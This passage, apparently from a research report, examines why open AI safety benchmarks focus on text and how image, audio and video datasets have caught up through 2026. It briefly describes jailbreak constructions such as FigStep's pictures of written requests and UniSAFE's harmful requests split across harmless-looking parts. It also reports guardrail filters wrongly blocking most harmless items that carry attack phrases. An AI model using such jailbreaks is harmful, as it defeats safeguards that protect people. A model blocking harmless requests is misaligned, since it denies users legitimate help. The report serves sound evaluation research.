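Machine-written text also became cheap to produce before machine-made video did. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited nearly 4,000 public AI training datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. In their text datasets, the amount of machine-written text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount from encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% in 2024. In the video datasets, the big increase came in 2024 with VidProM, which contains nearly seven million generated clips.

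The cost of producing test items cannot fully explain why text dominates. Most tests of image and video generators need only written prompts, which cost no more to write than prompts for a chatbot, yet at the end of 2023 there were few evaluations for image output and apparently none for video. Most of the extra expense of these tests comes from generating and judging the results.

In trial runs of AssurAI, the Korean dataset, Lim and colleagues sent 1,160 prompts to an image generator, whose safety filters blocked about 40% of them even after up to three attempts. A judge can score a chatbot's refusal, but a blocked picture leaves nothing to score, so the group had to report these cases separately. In one category of prompts, only three pictures remained, and the margin of error on their average score was almost five points on a five-point scale.

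The group ran each of the 430 video prompts only once, because the provider allowed ten generations a minute. At that speed a full run takes at least 43 minutes, so repeating it would have been slow but possible. People testing text models can avoid such limits more easily. For example, the same group ran four open language models locally, in a compressed form that needs less computing power.

Human judgment is the other expense. Both DeepMind papers describe human raters as costly and slow, and warn that the work can put them at risk. The papers discuss raters in general and do not compare modalities. If pictures are more memorable than text, labelling thousands of violent images is probably worse for a person than labelling thousands of violent sentences. But that is an inference from research on memory, and neither paper has data on annotators' health.

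Academic incentives may make this worse. Eriksson et al. report that dataset work has lower status in machine learning than model work. Researchers who expect little credit for a dataset have a reason to choose the cheapest kind. The meta-review does not apply this finding to modality, and the connection would be hard to test without knowing which projects people considered and abandoned.

Testing the cost explanation properly would require comparing the money and hours spent per usable item in each modality, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Machine-generated image datasets as large as SafeAtlas-VL are evidence against a simple version of the explanation, and suggest that careful human judgment is now the main cost.

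### Legal limits

The law restricts some pictures much more than descriptions of them. Possessing photographs of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so researchers cannot simply collect examples to test whether a filter recognises them. They can write requests for such material and check that a model refuses. AssurAI can include child sexual abuse as one of its 35 risk categories because all its items are written prompts. This legal barrier affects only a small part of what safety datasets test, so it can explain only a small part of the imbalance.

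Ownership and consent can also make images and audio harder to publish than text. People wrote roughly half of the datasets in SafetyPrompts by hand, and the writers were usually the researchers themselves, who could publish their work without asking anyone. A real photograph or recording usually belongs to somebody else, and may show or identify a person who never agreed to appear in a dataset.

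In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video data. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to collect videos automatically, even when their creators chose a permissive licence. Creators have sued Nvidia and OpenAI for allegedly training on YouTube videos without permission.

The audit offers little support for the idea that such restrictions hold back non-text data in particular. Longpre's group found licences forbidding commercial use on 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets. When they traced the data back to its sources, they found that sources with some form of non-commercial restriction supplied 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video, by volume. The restrictions on text often came from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers to use a model's output to build a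 competing model.

By that measure, speech is the least restricted of the three but has very few safety datasets, while text is almost entirely restricted and has the most. Formal restrictions therefore do not predict where datasets exist. They may still matter in practice if researchers worry more about being sued over somebody's video than about breaking a chatbot's terms. Longpre's group treat it as an open legal question whether any of these restrictions would hold up in court.

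The group also found that universities and other academic organisations released 71% of the video datasets and 47% of the speech datasets, but only 16% of the text datasets. They suggest companies may see greater privacy risks in publishing video and speech. Companies may also keep video to themselves because it is valuable for training, and the audit provides no way to distinguish between these motives.

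### Missing tools

Lim's group ran AssurAI's text items in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) open-source framework for evaluating AI models. Inspect had limited support for other modalities, so they wrote a separate script to call the image, audio and video models and score the results. This limited what they could learn about those modalities, in each of which they tested only one model, compared with four on text.

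Inspect has accepted audio and video as input since January 2025, ten months before AssurAI appeared, but AssurAI's prompts are all text, so testing with them requires support for output. UK AISI's *Multimodal*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains how to collect images from some OpenAI and Google models but describes no way to collect audio or video. Lim's group could therefore test their 1,160 image prompts within Inspect, but they would probably still need their own script for the 760 audio and video prompts. Even as input, audio works only with one OpenAI model, Google's Gemini models and Mistral's Voxtral models, and video works only with Gemini.

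Someone who relied on UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* for safety testing would test mainly text. The collection, created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, contains community-contributed tests for the Inspect framework. Its "Safeguards" group has 15 tests, and none of their descriptions mentions images, audio or video. Its "Multimodal" group has four tests, but they all measure ability, such as answering questions about scanned documents or finding small details in crowded pictures.

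Other tools added support during 2026. lmms-eval, an open framework for multimodal models, gained a basic set of safety tests on 27 February, according to its *Changelog* (2026). These measure how often jailbreaks succeed, how often the model refuses, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how toxic its answers are. In June, Wochinger's *Multi-modal datasets* (2026) announced that users of Langfuse, a general tool for testing AI applications, could attach images, audio and video to test items.

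Scoring has developed more slowly than input. When Rauh's group wrote their review, researchers were already using language models to generate test prompts and classify answers as harmful, but only for text. Lim's group worked around this limit by using transcripts and single video frames.

At least some tools can now score media directly. Dreadnode (2026), which makes software for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, introduced a judge in July that examines generated images, audio and video. Its scorer previously converted such output into a text string. The release note gives no evidence of the judge's accuracy.

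In the Multi2AV-Safety study, AI judges disagreed about so many of the generated videos that human experts rated every output instead. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, but when they disagree, testers still need people to decide.

Missing tools seem to be a secondary cause. Several of the main image datasets date from 2024, before most of these improvements, and Lim's group finished and released AssurAI by writing their own code. Better tools probably affect how often people use a dataset more than whether it exists. Use still matters, because researchers are more likely to borrow items from a dataset they already know. Missing tools would look like a more important cause if the number of audio and video safety datasets rose sharply in the year or two after frameworks began to support them.

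### Data in machine learning generally

Safety researchers might have few audio and video datasets because such datasets are scarce across machine learning. The audit by Longpre's group is the best available source for checking this, because it covers text, speech and video in one study.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the audit includes | Datasets for the later stages of training language models | Datasets mainly for speech recognition | Datasets for popular video tasks that are published, highly cited or have at least 100 downloads |
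| Datasets | 3,717, in 108 collections | 95 | 104 |
| Volume | 2.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 775,000 hours | 1.13 million hours |

Text makes up 95% of the datasets in the table and also far exceeds speech in volume. At 150 words a minute, the 775,000 hours of speech would come to about seven billion words, well under 1% of the volume of text.

DeepMind's repository from the same period has 173 rows for text output, four for audio output and none for video. Text's share is about 98%, leaving out images, which the audit does not cover. The approximate sorting of Yu's 210 benchmarks gives 99%, with 158 text entries, two mainly about video and none for audio. Safety therefore looks slightly more skewed towards text than machine learning as a whole, but the difference comes down to a handful of entries. With nine audio and video rows instead of four, the repository would have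 matched the audit's 95%.

The audit's proportions are not a reliable baseline. Longpre's group selected datasets separately for each modality because datasets in each one circulate differently. Researchers often repackage small text datasets into large collections, which happens less with speech and video. The audit counts every text dataset inside a collection, an average of about 34 each, which puts text at 95%. If each collection counted as one, text would have 108 of 307 entries, or 35%, and safety would look much more skewed toward text than the rest of the field. Counting individual datasets seems closer to how safety reviews work, since they usually list datasets separately, but the text share depends heavily on this choice.

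The selection rules also differ by modality. The text part excludes the huge collections of web pages that developers first train language models on, and the speech part leaves out most datasets unrelated to speech recognition, such as music. For video, the group chose a broad range of tasks because datasets for generating video from text were scarce. They did not aim to estimate how the world's datasets divide between modalities, and their counts should not be used that way.

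The absence of images is a larger problem for the comparison. Computer vision researchers have long published their datasets, so including images would probably reduce text's share of machine learning datasets considerably. It would also reduce text's share of the safety counts, where images are the second most common modality, and the audit doesn't show which share would fall further.

A fair comparison would take a random sample of all Hugging Face datasets and another of safety datasets, classify both by input and output under the same rules, and compare the shares. Longpre's group warn that widely used speech and video datasets are often hosted elsewhere, so the samples would need to include other sites too. If the shares were about the same, the shortage of audio and video safety datasets would mostly result from how machine learning researchers collect data. If text's share were clearly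 higher among the safety datasets, something specific to safety research would have to explain the difference.

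## How fast the balance has shifted since 2024

Since DeepMind's count, researchers have released many more image, audio and video datasets, but also many more text datasets. The balance can be measured as a stock share, the percentage of all existing datasets that are non-text, or as a flow share, the percentage of new datasets in a given period that are non-text. When researchers change what they build, the flow share changes at once, but the stock share changes slowly because the total still includes every old dataset.

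### Stock and flow

The two shares are linked by a weighted average:

new share = (old share × old total + flow share × new items) / (old total + new items)

If a collection had 200 evaluations, 50 of them non-text, and researchers added 200 more, half of them non-text, the non-text share would rise from 25% to 37.5% (150 of 400). Another 200 with the same mix would bring it to 41.7%. Reaching 45% would take 800 new evaluations in all, and the share would stay below 50% unless more than half of the new evaluations were non-text.

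A large catalogue can consist mostly of text datasets even while new papers introduce image and video benchmarks every month.

The formula also works backwards. Two stock counts made by the same rules give the flow share between them:

flow share = (new share × new total − old share × old total) / new items

When few datasets are new, small errors can change the result a lot. If 20 datasets joined a collection between two counts, misclassifying two of them could move a modality's share of the new datasets by ten percentage points. Changing the rules between counts would distort the result even more.

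### Counts from 2025 and 2026

We found no review, catalogue or survey from 2025 or 2026 that repeats DeepMind's 2023 count by the same rules, though one may exist. Several are similar enough to be mistaken for a repeat.

Solanke's catalogue of 195 benchmarks is the best candidate for a breakdown by modality because its spreadsheet has a field for it. The April 2026 paper describing the catalogue reports that 165 of the benchmarks are only in English and 170 are only for evaluation, but it doesn't give the share in each modality.

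The catalogue's yearly trend conflicts with the one in SafetyPrompts. Solanke counts 57 benchmarks from 2023, 307% more than the year before, followed by a fall of 18% in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025. That implies about 14 benchmarks in 2022 and 47 in 2024. Röttger and colleagues found 17, 43 and 59 text datasets in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so their count rose by 37% in 2024, while Solanke's fell. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to curating them. It is at least as likely that the catalogue is missing recent work, since maintainers need time to find new papers, so the apparent slowdown is not good evidence that the number of text datasets has stopped growing.

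Other surveys have a narrower scope. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, but groups them by type of risk. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists benchmarks for one kind of system. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) introduces a benchmark for models that read images. It includes a table that sorts existing datasets by input, and concludes that most are text-only or image-only. However, the table was compiled as background for the new benchmark, and it includes old datasets for classifiers, the earliest from 2017.

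*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent list covering all four modalities. It tests guardrails, the filters that screen what users send to a model, and merges 37 existing datasets into about 184,000 items.

| Source | What it covers | Date | What it gives on modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | January 2026 | No shares, but titles suggest about 158 are text only |
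| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks | April 2026 | Recorded in the spreadsheet, no shares in the paper |
| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | 40 agent benchmarks | To March 2026 | None |
| *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* | Benchmarks for vision-language models | February 2025 | One kind of system only |
| *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* | Datasets compared with a new benchmark | February 2025 | Includes six with text input, three with images and four with both |
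| Wang and colleagues (*Omni-UBench*) | 37 datasets merged into one test | October 2026 | 15 text, 14 image, 3 audio, 3 video, 2 with several forms |

Seven of Wang's 37 sources contain only harmless material, such as general knowledge questions, which the group used either to train its own filters or to check that filters do not block ordinary requests. Of the other 30, which include harmful items, 13 (43%) are text, ten are image, three are audio, two are video, and two cover several modalities. The 43% is not an estimate of text's share of all available datasets, because Wang's group wanted every modality in the test and so took a small sample of the text datasets and probably a much larger part of the audio ones.

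Joining the other figures on a chart would mislead in the opposite direction, by making the balance look unchanged for more than two years. Weidinger and colleagues put text at 75% in October 2023, and the rough sorting of Yu's sample also gives 75% (158 of 210), but the match is a coincidence. Weidinger's group classified tests by output and included only generative systems, while the later figure counts benchmarks with text as both input and output, in a sample that includes face recognition and deepfake detection.

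### First releases, half-year by half-year

Release dates are the best available substitute. They show when each kind of dataset began to appear, but not its share of all existing datasets. The table below covers datasets that take images, audio or video as input, grouped by the half-year of their first public paper.

The dataset names come from Wang's sources, the 2025 survey of vision-language models, the comparison table by Pan and colleagues, and the datasets that Zhu and colleagues used for their filter. Another source is *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025), which introduces an image-and-text dataset called RMS and tests models on five earlier ones. The newest entries come from the papers that introduced them. The table omits Omni-UBench, which mostly reuses other datasets, and collections for conventional classifiers, such as HateMM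 and MuTox.

| First paper | Images, usually with text | Audio | Video | Several forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | | | | |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | FigStep, VLSafe, MM-SafetyBench | | | |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | RTVLM, VLGuard, HADES, AVIBench, Ch3Ef, JailBreakV-28K, UnsafeBench, LlavaGuard, MultiTrust, SPA-VL, SIUO, MOSSBench | Speech recordings by Yang and colleagues | | |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | MSSBench, VLSBench, MML-SafeBench | AIAH | SafeWatch-Bench | SafeBench |
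| Jan–Jun 2025 | MSTS, the benchmark in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, MMSafe-PO, USB | AudioTrust, AJailBench | Video-SafetyBench | VA-SafetyBench |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | RMS, VLSU | AdvBench requests in six emotions | | Omni-SafetyBench, OutSafe-Bench |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | UniSAFE, the benchmark in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* | CoSafe requests as speech | | MCBench |
| Jul–Nov 2026 | SafeAtlas-VL | | | Multi2AV-Safety |
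| 2026, half-year unclear | | VoxSafeBench, RedVox, LALM-as-a-Judge | *Safety for Whom?* | |

The date of a dataset's first paper is a better marker of when it appeared than the year in most comparison tables, which usually give the conference year. *Omni-UBench* dates Video-SafetyBench to 2026, but Pan's group had already listed that dataset in August 2025. Most tables date MM-SafetyBench to 2024, while *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* dates it to 2023, because the preprint came out in November 2023 and the conference version the next year. VLSU and USB have 2026 conference versions but appeared as preprints in 2025. Because the field is so young, an error of one year is enough to reorder the whole sequence of datasets.

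Here are the same datasets by year, beside the number of new open text datasets that Röttger and colleagues counted.

| Year | New text datasets | Image datasets | Audio, video or several forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 59 | 15 | 4 |
| 2025 | No full count | 6 | 7 |
| 2026, to November | No full count | 3 | 7 |

The number of new non-text datasets rose from three in 2023 to 19 in 2024, while new text datasets rose from 43 to 59. These counts overstate the shift because the table leaves out written prompts for image and video generators, several of which already existed in 2023. Adding the eight image-generator datasets reviewed by Bavalatti and colleagues and the two 2024 video-generator benchmarks in the table by Jiang and colleagues raises the non-text count by five in each year, to eight and 24. With these included, there were between five and six new text datasets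 for every new non-text one in 2023, and about two and a half in 2024.

These ratios aren't reliable estimates of flow shares. Röttger's group searched systematically for text datasets, whereas the non-text datasets come from lists compiled for other purposes. Several of those lists date from 2025 or later and may omit minor image datasets from 2023 that had been forgotten by then. But omissions could account for the whole increase only if the lists missed about nine or ten non-text datasets from 2023 and none from 2024. The flow share almost certainly rose in 2024, but nobody has measured by how much.

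The table's counts for 2025 and 2026 are much less reliable. The apparent drop in image datasets, from 15 to six to three, probably has the same cause as the decline in Solanke's catalogue. List-makers choose datasets that people already use, and a benchmark released last spring has had little time to gain users. For example, Jiang's group cites an audio safety dataset that NVIDIA published on Hugging Face under its Nemotron name, but none of the lists behind the table includes it.

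The change in the mix of modalities is more credible than the change in the total. Every non-text dataset in the 2023 row takes images, but more than half of those from 2025 onwards take audio, video or several modalities together. Some of this shift comes from how the later rows were compiled, since their source papers include several on speech models. Still, no dataset of spoken or combined input for these systems appears before 2024, and at least one appears in every half-year after that.

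### The lag between a capability and its first test

Comparing these dates with the releases of well-known models gives a rough estimate of how long each new capability went without an open safety dataset. Each gap starts in the month a prominent model with the capability became available or, for Sora, the month OpenAI first showed it.

| Capability | Prominent model | First dataset found | Lag |
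|---|---|---|---|
| Making images from text | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | I2P, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Answering questions about images | GPT-4V, September 2023 | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, November 2023 | 2 months |
| Understanding speech directly | Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | Recordings by Yang and colleagues, June 2024 | 2 months |
| Making video from text | Sora preview, February 2024 | SafeSora, June 2024 | 4 months |
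| Answering questions about video | Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | VA-SafetyBench, February 2025 | 10 months |
| Combining several pictures into a new one | GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | UniSAFE, March 2026 | 12 months |
| Making video with sound | Veo 3, May 2025 | Multi2AV-Safety, August 2026 | 15 months |
| Taking sound and pictures together | Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | Omni-SafetyBench, August 2025 | 16 months |

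(I2P usually has the date 2023, from its conference version.)

The table has only eight cases. When a model gained one new form of input or output, a dataset followed within about four months, but the first test of video questions took ten months, and tests of combinations took a year or more.

Researchers can quickly convert existing written prompts into pictures, which probably accounts for part of the difference. FigStep, for example, pairs pictures of written requests with a harmless instruction to fill in the list shown. Tests of combinations take more design work. For UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues had to isolate what made a request unsafe, place it in an ordinary setting, and then split it between pictures and instructions that would each look harmless alone. Access to models also mattered. When Pan's group tested models in 2025, Gemini was the only closed family whose programming interface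 accepted pictures, sound and text in one request, so most outside researchers had little to test.

The lags depend on the starting points, which are debatable. Counting from the April 2023 release of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, would make the lag for images seven months instead of two. Runway opened its Gen-2 video generator to the public in June 2023, a year before SafeSora. A later starting point could eliminate the lag for speech, since the first speech dataset came out three months before ChatGPT's more natural voice mode reached paying users in September 2024.

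One end point is also doubtful, because SafeBench first appeared in October 2024 and *Omni-UBench* lists it as containing items that combine a picture, speech and text. If its first release already had those items, the lag for sound and pictures together shrinks from 16 months to six, and Pan's group was wrong to write that no benchmark contained joint audio-visual input.

A modality's first dataset can also leave much of it untested. Yang's group made its June 2024 recordings from only 180 transcripts, and no dataset tested whether models notice a child's voice until VoxSafeBench in 2026. In 2023, DeepMind's team pointed out that nobody had a tool to check whether generative systems produce worse speech in some accents than in others. None of the datasets in the timeline appears to fill that gap, so this harm still seems to lack a test ten years after WaveNet produced natural-sounding speech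 in 2016.

### What is catching up

Image understanding has progressed the most. By November 2026, there were enough datasets on one narrow question, whether a request is safe in the situation a picture shows, for *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) to audit them as a group. Such audits usually come only after the basic shortage has passed. Image datasets have also become more varied. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced MMSafe-PO, a training set of 5,667 instructions with pictures, each with a preferred and a rejected response. About half include earlier conversation turns, and the top-level harm categories closely match those in DeepMind's survey.

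Video generation started with no safety datasets but is catching up quickly, with seven benchmarks in Jiang's table. The number of audio datasets has grown steadily from a very small base, and they still rely heavily on converted prompts.

Shared industry tests have been slower than research to expand beyond text. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. That version covers only text. MLCommons built trial image datasets at the same time, including 774 prompts for image generators, but they were for internal use and so do not add to the count of open datasets. In the trial for models that read images, commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time and open ones up to 14%.

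### Combinations that still lack a dataset

The easiest gap to overlook is a lack of harmless requests. A filter that blocks everything would score well on a test made only of harmful items. XSTest addresses this for text with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and MOSSBench has 300 items that do a similar job for images. For sound and video, Wang's group made its own 636 audio items and 1,998 video items by attaching stock phrases from known attacks to harmless material, such as an instruction to list the steps for the activity shown.

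Filters did badly on harmless items that contained the stock phrase. Wang's group trained one filter from the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and it accepted at least 98% of ordinary harmless items with images, audio or video. When the stock phrase was present, it wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless images, 51% of the audio clips and 69% of the videos. The filter had evidently learned to react to the wording, which would have counted as success on a benchmark with only harmful items.

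Safety training data is also uneven across modalities. In August 2025, Pan's group looked for safety training datasets and found only text and image-text ones. Wang's group put together 9,426 training items for its filters: 4,516 of text, 3,060 of images with text and 1,850 of audio with text. It left out video to test whether the training would carry over. The filter built from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still caught 87% of the harmful items in Video-SafetyBench, which suggests that a shortage of video training data may matter less than a shortage of video tests. But the filter also readily flagged harmless videos with suspicious wording, so it may have caught some of the harmful items because of their text.

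Hardly any input-side datasets cover harm that arises only when video and sound combine. Omni-SafetyBench puts the same harmful phrase in both the speech and the picture or video, so a model that understands either one has enough information to refuse. Pan and colleagues describe the two as redundant. MCBench includes items that become unsafe only in combination, but its pictures are still. *Safety for Whom?* comes closest, since it pairs a video with a spoken question, though the speech is synthesized from a written question. No dataset in the timeline tests a moving scene, a background noise and a tone of voice that are each harmless alone and dangerous only together.

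Generated speech and sound are in a similar position. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) introduced GVS-Bench, which tests a value, such as refusing to give dangerous guidance, with separate prompts for text, image, video and audio generation. Lim and colleagues took much the same approach in AssurAI, and both start from written text. Developers who want to know whether a conversational system's voice could mislead or demean the person talking to it will find far fewer ready-made tests than developers of chatbots or image generators.
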